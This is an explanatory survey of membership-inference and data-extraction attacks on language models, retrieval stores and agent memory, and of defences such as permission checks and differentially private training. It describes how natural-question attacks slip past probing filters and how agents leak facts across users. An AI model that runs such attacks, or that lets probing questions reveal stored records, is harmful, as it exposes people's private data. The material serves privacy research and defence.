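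After ten passes over the fine-tuning data, the attack had an average true-positive rate of 46.9% at a false-positive rate of 1%. A simple comparison with the base model reached about 10%. Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, object that ten passes make a model so vulnerable that many attacks do well. When Ilić and colleagues ran the published code on LoRA models after three passes, it identified only 5% to 22% of members.

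### Full fine-tuning and small adapters

Ilić and colleagues' own attack needs only the base model as a reference and uses only positions where the fine-tuned model's most likely token is wrong. A training step raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. This factor is 0.05 for a token at 95% and 0.98 for one at 2%, so training is easier to detect on tokens the model predicts badly. At these positions, the attack adds up all increases in log-probability since fine-tuning and divides the total by the sum of all decreases.

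The table shows the share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 1%. Each model trained for three passes on 10,000 news texts of 128 tokens.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

If one in 40 candidate records had been used for fine-tuning, 72% of the attacker's flags would be correct for the fully fine-tuned Llama 2 and 31% for the LoRA version. With a stricter threshold that lowered the false-positive rate to 0.1%, the attack still identified 98.1% of the fully fine-tuned model's fine-tuning records, which would raise the share of correct flags to 96%.

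LoRA helps, but possibly by less than the table suggests. Ilić and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update, for both methods, but developers usually choose a much lower rate for full fine-tuning. The results for LoRA also varied widely with the model and the text. On abstracts of medical papers, the attack identified 46.4% of members for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but only 6.5% for Qwen3 14B. On company emails, it identified under 4% for every model tested, even though the AUC reached 0.89.

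Ran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with LoRA for three passes over 8,000 medical exam questions. Their best attack had an AUC of 0.775 with the base model as a reference and 0.689 without it. In a test on news articles, the base model was a better reference than a self-prompted model or one fine-tuned on similar articles. Ran and colleagues do not report true-positive rates at low false-positive rates, so it is hard to say how many people an attacker could expose with confidence.

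Membership is also easier to detect when the adapter is larger. *JUMP* (2026) tests diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. After four passes over 1,000 research papers, the attack's AUC was 0.512 with the smallest adapter, 0.675 with the largest and 0.938 with full fine-tuning. But a small adapter doesn't offer much protection after many passes. In Fu and colleagues' ten-pass tests, the AUC was between 0.87 and 0.91 even for a method that trained only 0.6 million parameters.

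### Clinical notes

Two studies of medical models reached very different results, largely because they tested different attacks. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on Llemr, a model that answers questions about hospital records, using 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 others. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a simple loss test identified 1.46% of the training pairs, barely better than guessing. Paraphrased pairs worked about as well (1.59%), but the signal was too weak to show much about whether an attacker needs the exact wording. The test didn't use the base model as a reference, so a stronger attack might identify more.

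Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained Qwen3.5-9B for three passes on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients. Their attacker knows a patient's name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and clinic, which an appointment reminder might show, but has no note to test and asks the model to write it. In 95.9% of cases, the output contained a passage of at least 30 tokens copied from the patient's real notes.

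The researchers then examined whether the generated notes revealed diagnoses. Among notes that mentioned the condition, the AUC for telling patients who had it from those who didn't was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. For patients of similar age, sex and number of notes who were not in the training data, it was about 0.62 and 0.50. The difference shows that the notes leaked information the model had learned about individual patients, beyond what their age and sex would predict. An attacker who knew only public details, such as age and occupation, did no better than chance.

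The setting was unfavourable to privacy because the notes still contained names, every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and the model had no chat training. Such training might have made it less likely to continue notes word for word. About 36% of the copied tokens came from standard phrases, such as lists of normal findings, that reveal nothing about a patient.

### Synthetic text from a fine-tuned model

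Some organisations keep the fine-tuned model private and publish only text it generates, as a substitute for the original records. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested whether such text still reveals membership. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B with LoRA for one pass on about 43,000 excerpts from film reviews. They prepared 1,000 canaries and inserted about half of them into the training data, 12 times each. The attacker counts pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text and uses the counts to estimate each canary's probability. The attacker then compares this estimate with the probabilities expected from reference models trained with and without the canary.

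At a false-positive rate of 1%, an attacker who could query the model identified 97.2% of canaries with unusual wording, while one who saw only the synthetic text identified 4.2%. For canaries taken from real reviews, the rates were 14.8% and 10.4%. An unusual record strongly affects the model, but the model rarely produces similar text when prompted for a typical review. Records that resemble the rest of the data are therefore more exposed in the synthetic text, whereas membership inference usually works better on unusual records.

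Publishing synthetic text instead of the model still reduced the risk considerably. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the model, and the synthetic text almost never contained eight consecutive words from a canary. The test also favoured the attacker, who knew all the other training records and the training procedure.

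### What the attacker needs

An attacker needs three things to use the base-model score: the candidate record, the base model and the probabilities that the fine-tuned model assigns to the record's tokens. Anyone who downloads a published adapter can compute these probabilities, and the adapter's description normally names the base model. The test is weaker if the attacker must use a different reference model. In Ilić and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, replacing the base model with the much smaller DistilGPT2 lowered the AUC from 0.895 to 0.789.

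Hosted services are harder to attack. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) notes that many show only the generated text or the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. An attacker could still estimate a text's probability by counting how often it appears across many answers. The 40-token record in the example has a probability of about e⁻⁸⁴ under the fine-tuned model, so the whole record would practically never appear. But if the service continues a given text, the attacker can supply the record's opening and count how often the record's next token follows. A token with the example's average loss would follow about 12 times in 100 under the fine-tuned model and 5 or 6 times in 100 under the base model.

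At 100 answers per token, the whole record takes 4,000 requests. Many of the most informative tokens would still not appear, because the model gives them low probabilities. Other attacks compare the meaning of the generated text with that of the real text instead of using probabilities. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes one designed for fine-tuned models.

### Simple defences

Stopping fine-tuning after one pass over the data weakens the membership signal and may barely affect the model's performance. For Mistral 7B on film reviews, Meeus and colleagues found that the loss on unseen text stopped improving after the first pass. But one pass isn't safe by itself, as the 54.1% for GPT-2 XL shows.

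Two other changes to training weakened the attacks in Ran and colleagues' tests on Llama 2. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the adapter at each training step, lowered the best attack's AUC by up to 0.154 when the dropout rate was 95%, without much loss of quality. Restricting the adapter to one kind of layer cut the AUC from 0.765 to 0.585 on news articles and made the model's predictions only slightly worse.

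**Removing duplicates.** A record that appears several times in the training data is trained on several times, even if the developer makes only one pass through the data. Clinical notes repeat a lot of text because doctors copy it from one visit to the next. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 37.5% of the copied passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. Deleting identical notes would miss most of this repetition, so a hospital would have to look for repeated passages within each patient's history. The researchers didn't train a model on cleaned notes, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

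**Withholding probabilities** blocks the direct calculation of the base-model score and barely affects ordinary users. It offers no protection once the adapter is public, and it wouldn't have stopped the clinical-notes attack, which used only generated text.

**Separate adapters.** In *AdapterSwap* (2024), the developer divides the data by who may read it and trains a LoRA adapter on each part, which only those readers can use. A cardiologist's questions would go to the base model plus the cardiology adapter, and a billing clerk's to the base model plus the billing adapter. Since neither the base model nor the billing adapter was trained on the cardiology notes, the clerk couldn't use a membership test to find out whether a record was among them. The cardiologist could still run one, but it would reveal little that they couldn't look up.

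Access rights control who can query an adapter but don't change what it has learned. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a method that unlocks adapters with secret keys, and acknowledges that the method doesn't protect against a stolen key or an authorised user. Splitting the data by group also leaves each adapter with fewer records, which probably makes each record easier for group members to detect. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the resources needed to train and maintain the adapters grow with the number of groups.

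Separate adapters work best when the people who use a model are also allowed to read its training records. If a company fine-tunes a model on one client's letters and sells it to other clients, who aren't allowed to read those letters, it would need private fine-tuning for a guarantee that covers every user.

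## Finding out what is in a document store or an agent's memory

Instead of fine-tuning a model on their records, many companies leave it unchanged and let it fetch records when needed from a document store or an agent's memory. The model's parameters then hold no trace of the records, but a user whose question makes the system fetch a record may be able to tell from the answer that the record exists. Its existence can itself be confidential, as with a complaint against a named employee or a contract for an unannounced takeover.

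### Why stored records are easier to detect

A retrieval system typically converts a question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares it with the lists for the stored documents, and copies the few closest documents into the model's prompt. A document stored only once can therefore supply the answer directly, whereas Banaei and colleagues found that training on a document once made each of the document's tokens only about 2% more likely.

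The attacker needs only the candidate document and permission to ask questions, not token probabilities or a reference model. Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, showed that the attack depends on the retrieved text. Their attack on a system built with Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC between 0.80 and 0.94 on three document collections. When they sent the same questions with retrieval switched off, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing.

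### From direct questions to natural ones

In the simplest attack, the attacker quotes a passage and asks the system whether it appears in its context. In another, the attacker submits the first half of a document and measures how closely the reply matches the original. In a third, the attacker blanks out words and counts how many the system fills in correctly. In *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared these with their own method, the Interrogation Attack, which uses natural questions. They also measured how often each attack's messages were flagged by two filters, GPT-4o with instructions to look for such probing and Lakera Guard, a commercial product.

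| What the attacker sends | Requests per document | Success | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by Lakera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct question about a passage | 1 | Accuracy 52% to 81% | 100% | 16% |
| The first half of the document | 1 | AUC 0.68 to 0.83 | 63% | 7% |
| The text with words blanked out | 1 | AUC 0.71 to 0.91 | 93% | 97% |
| Natural questions (Interrogation Attack) | 30 | AUC 0.93 to 0.995 | 1% | 5% |

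The direct question worked badly even without a filter, with an accuracy of at most 55% for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Lakera flagged the natural questions less often than it flagged genuine questions to a medical chatbot (13%).

In the Interrogation Attack, a language model reads the candidate document and writes a short description of its topic and 30 yes-or-no questions about its details. The attacker puts the description in front of every question so that the system fetches the document if the store contains it. A second language model works out the correct answers from the document. The attacker then computes

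score = (correct answers − λ × "I don't know" answers) / number of questions

where λ sets the penalty for an "I don't know", which is a stronger sign than a wrong answer that the document is missing. With λ = 1, a system that answers 26 of 30 questions correctly and replies "I don't know" once scores 0.83. A system with 12 correct answers and 10 "I don't know" replies scores 0.07.

Naseh and colleagues tested a membership inference attack on 1,000 stored and 1,000 absent documents from each of three public collections of scientific and medical papers, using four models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified between 26% and 91% of the stored documents. It cost less than two cents per document at early-2025 prices.

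False alarms would probably be more common in practice, because the researchers removed near-copies of the absent documents from the collections. A company's store usually contains drafts, successive versions and emails that quote one another. Even in the cleaned collections, an absent document scored higher when the store held a fairly similar one. A model could also guess the answers to some questions without any document, such as a published example that asks whether a sealed outer shell is typical of spherical robots. Short notes are fairly safe from this attack, because two lines of text don't contain enough material for 30 useful questions.

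#### Why five questions can be enough

Nguyen and colleagues reduced the attack to five questions by asking open ones, such as which technique a paper proposes and what evidence it reports. A small language model then checks whether the document supports each sentence of each answer. An answer earns a point if the document supports at least one of its sentences and loses a point if it states that the information is missing. The attacker averages the five scores.

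An open question can reveal much more than a yes-or-no question. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time when the store holds the document and 50% of the time when it doesn't. Each correct answer multiplies the odds of membership by 1.8, so five in a row multiply them by about 19. Suppose also that an answer to an open question contains a fact from the document 80% of the time when the store holds the document and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Four answers that contain such a fact and one that doesn't multiply the odds by 8⁴ × (0.2 / 0.9), or about 910. This calculation treats the answers as independent, which may overstate the attacker's evidence, because one similar document in the store could supply all four facts.

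When Nguyen and colleagues limited the Interrogation Attack to five yes-or-no questions, it identified no stored documents at a false-positive rate of 1% in 11 of 12 tests. This is largely because a system that guesses will answer all five correctly once in 32 attempts, so even the strictest threshold would flag about 3% of absent documents. Five open-ended questions identified 31% to 91% of stored documents at the same false-positive rate.

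Open questions are not clearly better when the attacker can ask as many as they like. The Interrogation Attack, with its usual 30 questions, had a higher AUC in Naseh and colleagues' tests than the five-question attack had in Nguyen and colleagues' tests for all 12 combinations of model and collection, although the two set-ups differed in other ways. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the Interrogation Attack found more documents in seven of the 12. The open-question attack is cheaper and produces little traffic, so a limit on questions per user is unlikely to stop it. *E-MIA* (2026) continues this work with exam-style questions.

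### Filters and rewritten answers

Natural questions are hard to filter because genuine users ask them too. Nguyen and colleagues tested a language model as a filter, along with Mirabel, which measures how closely a question matches the stored documents. The table shows the share of questions each filter flagged.

| Collection | Language model: attack | Language model: genuine | Mirabel: attack | Mirabel: genuine |
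|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 6% | 3% | 74% | 60% |
| SCIDOCS | 26% | 15% | 99% | 88% |
| TREC-COVID | 6% | 8% | 45% | 52% |

On TREC-COVID, both filters flagged genuine questions more often than the attacker's. Counting flags per account would help only a little. On NFCorpus, if flags are independent, five attack questions would trigger the language model filter at least once 27% of the time, compared with 15% for five genuine questions.

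Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, designed Mirabel around the observation that an attacker's question is usually very similar to one stored document and much less similar to the rest. Mirabel computes the question's similarity to each of the n documents and takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the values except the highest. It flags the question if the highest value exceeds

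τ = μ + σ√(2 ln n) + cσ / √(2 ln n)

The first two terms approximate the highest similarity that chance would produce among n documents, and c controls the rate of false alarms. For an intended false-alarm rate of 5%, c is 2.97. With that value, the threshold in a store of 10,000 documents is about five standard deviations above the mean.

When Mirabel flags a question, it hides the matching document and lets the model answer from the others, because a refusal could help the attacker learn how to avoid the filter. But a genuine user who asks about one particular document may then get an answer that leaves out the document they need. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, this would have affected 52% to 88% of genuine questions. Choi and colleagues checked answer quality on general-knowledge questions about Wikipedia, which are less likely to point to a single document than a lawyer's question about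 a contract.

Three defences had little effect on the five-question attack. With Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, paraphrasing every question lowered the AUC by 0.01 to 0.05. Shuffling the fetched documents, or telling the model to summarise rather than quote them, changed it by less than 0.02. On NFCorpus, paraphrasing raised the AUC of an older attack, which submits half a document, from 0.71 to 0.88. Nguyen and colleagues report only AUCs for these defences, so their effect at low false-positive rates is unclear.

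*DCMI* (2025) suggests reducing each fetched document to a list of entities and the relations between them before the model answers. This removes details that an attacker could test but that a genuine user might need.

Naseh and colleagues doubt that an operator can prevent the attack without making the system less useful. The system would have to give deliberately worse answers when it has the document, which defeats the purpose of the store, or answer equally well without the document, in which case it wouldn't need the store. This argument applies to users who ask for exactly the facts in one document, but users who want an overview of many documents can do without some of the detail.

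### Testing for a fact in an agent's memory

An agent's memory gives an attacker less text than a document store does, because agents often reduce a conversation to short statements, such as "Alice bought a blue backpack at Target". Several memories may be about the same subject, so an agent can infer a fact that its memory doesn't contain.

Chen, Pang and Wang (2026), in *MRMMIA*, designed an attack for this situation. A language model turns the candidate statement into five recall questions about its details, each with a request for the source of the answer. For the backpack, one question might ask where Alice bought it and which memory supports the answer. The attack avoids yes-or-no questions because the agent could guess the answers or infer them from other memories. The language model then scores each reply:

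- 1 if the reply gives the right detail and cites the fact in the candidate statement
- 0.67 if it does the same in different words
- 0.33 if the detail is right but the source is missing, uncertain or an inference
- 0 if the detail is wrong or missing

The attacker averages the scores and compares the result with a threshold. Scores of 1, 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, for example, average 0.6.

Asking for a source helps separate memories from inferences. In one example, the agent's memory recorded that a credit card app sends special offers every week, but not that the user received any through it. When asked only how the user used the app, the agent stated as fact that the user received offers. When also asked for a source, it said the user "likely" received them, since such apps often send offers. Without requests for a source, the attack identified no stored facts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

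Chen and colleagues tested the attack on two memory programs, Mem0 and MemGPT, with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent's model. They took facts from three collections of conversations, stored some and held others back. For comparison, they tried a single general question about the topic and a version of the Interrogation Attack with five yes-or-no questions. The table shows results for an attacker who sees only the agent's replies. The last two columns give the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

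| Memory and conversations | AUC, one question | AUC, Interrogation Attack | AUC, MRMMIA | Facts found, Interrogation Attack | Facts found, MRMMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, PerLTQA | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0% | 72% |
| Mem0, LoCoMo | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0% | 45% |
| Mem0, MSC | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 43% | 84% |
| MemGPT, PerLTQA | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0% | 77% |
| MemGPT, LoCoMo | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0% | 57% |
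| MemGPT, MSC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 50% | 91% |

The single question found no facts at this rate in any test. The AUCs show little of the difference between the attacks. Two attacks designed for training data, which use the token probabilities of the agent's replies, had AUCs of only 0.56 to 0.78.

An attacker who tries facts at random would still often be wrong. Between 83% and 91% of MRMMIA's flags would be correct if one candidate fact in ten were in the memory, but 31% to 48% if one in a hundred were. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found only 5% to 34% of stored facts. It is better suited to confirming a specific suspicion, such as that a colleague has told the agent about a job offer.

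The researchers also made the attacker's task easier by putting the statements directly into the agent's memory and giving the attacker the same wording. A real attacker wouldn't know how the agent had phrased a fact. When the attacker had only a paraphrase, the attack found 36% to 80% of stored facts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The results are highest for MSC, but this may partly reflect how Chen and colleagues built the test. They took the stored facts from a first conversation and the absent facts from a second conversation between the same people, after removing repeated facts. The two groups could therefore differ in ways unrelated to membership, as in the pretraining test sets that a classifier could solve from the text alone. The other two collections avoid this problem because whole conversations or events were assigned to the two groups at random, but LoCoMo covers only ten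 users.

Chen and colleagues added a system prompt that forbade the agent to reveal, confirm or deny specific memories, but it had little effect. On Mem0 with PerLTQA, the share of facts found fell from 72% to 69%. They suggest stronger measures but didn't test them. For example, an agent could store facts in more general terms, such as "has a dietary restriction" instead of "has coeliac disease", but it would then give its own user worse restaurant recommendations.

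### Who can question the memory?

These results assume that the attacker can query an agent that reads the victim's memory. Chen and colleagues describe the attacker as a regular user, but they also define agent memory as a store that belongs to one user. If a service enforces that separation, regular users can query only their own memory.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Isolated but Exposed* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mem0 tie each user's memory to a unique identifier, so one user's questions can retrieve only that user's own records. To use MRMMIA against someone's ChatGPT memory, an attacker would first have to get into the victim's account, where they could probably read the conversations directly. Gao and colleagues also show that an agent can leak private facts to outside tools even when users' memories are kept separate.

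The assumption is realistic when several people share an agent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent learns one member's preferred methods for crystallography experiments and writes them into a common "playbook". When another member asks what the group is doing, the agent's summary may reveal unpublished work. A customer support bot with one memory for all customers would have the same weakness, because it might remember both how it solved a billing problem and which company had the problem.

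Companies share memory because it improves the agents' work. *PiSAs* (2026) measured this benefit and the resulting leakage in systems where several users' agents work together. Adding a partly shared memory raised the completeness of the agents' work from 58.9% to 65.5% and roughly halved the number of messages they exchanged. But it also raised the rate at which information was exposed to people who shouldn't see it from 11.0% to 36.5%. With private memories, the rate was 10.1%. These exposure rates count leaks during ordinary work, not successful attacks, but a curious colleague could still find the leaked information.

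*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a compromise in which agents share reusable experience, such as how to complete a task, but keep each user's preferences separate. This would protect a customer's delivery address better than the crystallographer's methods, because those methods are reusable experience. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a way to test such systems by planting private facts in the files an agent works with, such as a half-completed loan application, and checking whether any reach another user's memory. The labels that mark facts as private come from survey answers and vary from person to person, so a fixed list of sensitive topics would miss some private facts.

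### Checking permission before retrieval

A document store can serve several groups safely if it checks permissions before it searches. Ordinary retrieval ranks documents only by relevance. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested retrieval with and without these checks on 300 invented documents belonging to finance, engineering and legal departments. When a user from one department asked about another's documents, the system without checks retrieved forbidden text in 98% to 100% of cases, while the system with checks never did. The checks also blocked all 90 attempts to trick the system with malicious instructions, because the model never received the forbidden text and so couldn't reveal it.

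Checking permissions during a search also protects against membership inference. If a search by the finance department can't return the legal department's files, the answer can't depend on those files, whatever questions the finance department asks. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took several seconds to answer. Separate stores give similar protection, but Arceo and Narsing point out that costs rise with every tenant if each also gets its own models and tools. With permission checks, all tenants can use the same model.

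Some databases can't apply permissions during the search, so the system has to find the closest passages first and then discard the forbidden ones. In a large store, nearly all the closest passages may belong to other tenants, which leaves a legitimate user with almost nothing. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, this method leaked no forbidden text, but it found all the relevant passages in a store of 100 passages, 10% of them in a store of 1,000 and 0.2% in a store of 50,000. Databases that apply permissions during the search avoid this problem.

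The operator's server also has to enforce the check, because a user could modify a program on their own computer to skip it. In the tests, running the agent's whole sequence of searches and answers on the server added about three seconds per request, although the researchers expect the delay to be less noticeable if the server streams the answer.

An assistant that checks only the user's permissions can leak data when other people will see its output. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) considers an assistant that drafts replies to emails. If the user may read a salary list that the recipient may not, the draft could include salaries from it. An attacker could try to exploit this by emailing the user well-chosen questions. The assistant should therefore use only documents that everyone in the conversation may read.

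Arceo and Narsing exclude side channels, such as a shared prompt cache, and anything the model learned in training. An access check also can't help when a service has to answer everyone from records that no user may read. Choi and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that draws on private patient records to advise the public. Any user, including someone who wants to know whether a neighbour is a patient, may ask questions that cause the chatbot to fetch a record.

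## Training with differential privacy: VaultGemma

Small adapters, dropout and fewer passes over the data weaken the membership attacks tried so far, but someone may invent a better one. Differential privacy limits the success of any attack on the training data. To get this guarantee, a developer adds a measured amount of random noise during training, which reduces accuracy and requires a great deal of computing. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with about 1 billion parameters trained this way from the start.

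### The limit on membership inference

Training involves random choices, so the same data can lead to many different models. Suppose two datasets, D and D′, are identical except that one of them has an extra record. In the form that McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, use, a training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

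for every such pair of datasets, in either order, and every set O of possible models. Epsilon (ε) limits how much the extra record can change the probabilities. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions. A procedure that published each record outright with probability δ would still satisfy the definition, so developers keep δ tiny, usually around one divided by the number of records.

A limit on membership inference follows directly. Let O be all the models that would lead an attacker to answer "member" about a given record. The attack's true-positive rate is the probability of getting such a model when the training data include the record, and its false-positive rate is the probability of getting one when they don't. Therefore

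true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

At a false-positive rate of 1% and an epsilon of 2, an attack can identify at most 7.39 × 1%, or about 7.4%, of members. At an epsilon of 8, e^ε is 2,981, so the formula doesn't limit the true-positive rate. Applying the definition to the models that lead the attacker to answer "non-member" gives a second limit, but at this epsilon that limit is still 99.97%.

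The table ignores δ, which is too small to matter here.

| Epsilon | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest precision if 1 candidate in 1,000 is a member |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.73% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 75% |

These limits hold even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows every other record in the dataset. They also hold for anything that people later make from the model alone, such as synthetic text.

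### How DP-SGD works

The standard method is DP-SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. An ordinary training step computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss on a batch of examples. DP-SGD does this more cautiously:

1. It picks a random batch, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
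2. It computes a separate gradient for each example.
3. It clips each gradient, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed limit to exactly that limit. If the limit is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
4. It averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise from a normal distribution to every number in the result.
5. It updates the parameters with this noisy average.

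Clipping limits how much any one example can affect a step, and the noise is large enough to obscure an effect of that size. Every step still reveals a little information, so a program called a privacy accountant computes the total epsilon from the noise level, the batch size, the number of examples and the number of steps. Developers usually choose epsilon first, then use the accountant to calculate how much noise they need.

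Large batches help because the noise doesn't have to grow with the batch. One example can change the sum of the gradients by at most the clipping limit, whatever the batch size, so the same noise on the sum can hide it. Averaging then divides both the sum and the noise by the batch size. In VaultGemma's training, the noise on the sum had a standard deviation of 0.614 times the clipping limit for each parameter, and the average batch had 517,989 examples. Across a billion parameters, the noise in the average therefore had a total length of about 4% of the limit. With a batch of 1,024 and the same noise on the sum, it would have been about 19 times the limit, while the average gradient can never be longer than the limit. A smaller batch needs somewhat less noise, because each example is used less often, but the reduction is far too small to compensate.

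Differentially private training makes a model less accurate because the added noise hides weak patterns and clipping shrinks the gradients of unusual examples, from which the model would otherwise learn most. It also takes more computation because it uses large batches and needs a separate gradient for each example, whereas ordinary training needs only the batch's average gradient.

McKenna and colleagues measured these effects by training models with 4.5 to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They estimate that for a training run of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. Extra computation hardly helps beyond a certain point, which is about 10²⁰ operations for an epsilon of 1 and a dataset of 100 million people who each contribute one record. After that, a developer who wants a better model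 needs data from more people or a larger epsilon.

However, even with a much larger epsilon, private training still differs from non-private training. At an epsilon of 1,000, which offers no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best balance between model size and amount of training text was closer to the balance for an epsilon of 1 than to the one for non-private training.

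### How Google trained VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma on the same 13 trillion tokens as its earlier Gemma 2 models, cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives the privacy guarantee for each sequence as an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The short sequences left more computing power for larger batches, but they limit the model to reading about 750 words at a time.

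Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips. At an average of 517,989 sequences per step, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over the data. That is 53,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual recommendation of 20 for non-private training. The run took about 3 × 10²³ operations, using McKenna and colleagues' approximation of six operations per parameter per token. The same amount of compute could have trained a non-private model with about 50 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

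McKenna and colleagues had based their scaling laws on models that fill in missing words, so it wasn't obvious that the laws would apply to a model that writes text from left to right. Google adapted them for VaultGemma, and the final loss came within 1% of the prediction.

### Accuracy and memorisation

The table compares VaultGemma's scores, in per cent, with those of two non-private models: GPT-2, from 2019, and Gemma 3 1B, from 2025.

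| Benchmark | Task | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General-knowledge questions | 11.2 | 6.0 | 39.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how an everyday situation continues | 39.1 | 47.9 | 61.0 |
| ARC-Easy | School science questions | 51.8 | 51.1 | 71.3 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 68.0 | 70.5 | 77.4 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 62.0 | 61.8 | 68.8 |

Sinha and McKenna (2025) conclude in their announcement, *VaultGemma*, that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma uses the older data and training recipe of Gemma 2, so privacy doesn't account for the whole performance gap between it and Gemma 3.

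The gap is widest on TriviaQA, which tests knowledge of facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found the same weakness in longer texts. They had several models write Wikipedia articles from their titles, then measured the share of claims that the real articles supported. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B and 27.7% for GPT-2. On science topics, it scored 39.5%, about the same as GPT-2's 39.1%, while Gemma 3 1B reached 50.4%. The science articles were written after 2020, so VaultGemma had probably trained on them and GPT-2 couldn't have. Private training seems to have kept VaultGemma from learning much of their content.

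Google also tested whether VaultGemma reproduces its training data. It prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether the next 50 matched the original exactly or with up to 10% error. VaultGemma produced no matches. The non-private Gemma models all produced some, but the rate had already fallen from about 0.04% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to about 0.0005% for Gemma 3 1B. At Gemma 3's rate, a million samples would yield only about five matches. The test shows a clear improvement over Gemma 2, whose recipe VaultGemma shares, but only a slight one over the newest non-private model of its size. It doesn't measure membership inference, so protection against that attack rests on the differential privacy proof.

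Google's *vaultgemma-1b* model card describes VaultGemma as the largest open language model with private pretraining at the time of its release. Nobody appears to have published a larger one since, and Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their example of private pretraining in September 2026. Google released only the pretrained model, so others must train it to follow instructions before it can serve as a chatbot.

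### A sequence is not a person

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. According to Sinha and McKenna, if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model essentially doesn't learn it, but if many sequences mention it, the model can generally provide it. This lets the model learn useful facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but also that a particular person had an affair, if enough websites report it.

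The guarantee weakens quickly as a person's data spread over more sequences. Under the basic rule for groups, a procedure with an epsilon of ε for one record has an epsilon of kε for k records together, and a larger delta. For two of VaultGemma's sequences, epsilon is 4, which allows a true-positive rate of up to 55% at a false-positive rate of 1%. For three, epsilon is 6, and the formula no longer gives a useful limit. Tighter calculations exist for DP-SGD, but the guarantee still weakens in the same way as sequences are added.

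Even a single document can take up more than one unit, because Google split long documents into several sequences and included some documents up to seven times, counting each copy separately. By the basic rule, a short text that appears seven times has an epsilon of 14.

*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined how many emails each person had written in a collection from the energy company Enron. Half the senders had written no more than two, but one had written 5,049. An epsilon of 1 per email would protect the typical sender quite well but would not protect the most prolific one at all. Clinical notes raise the same problem. The patients in the study by Ronaghi and colleagues had an average of 14 notes each, so protecting each note separately would give a patient only weak protection.

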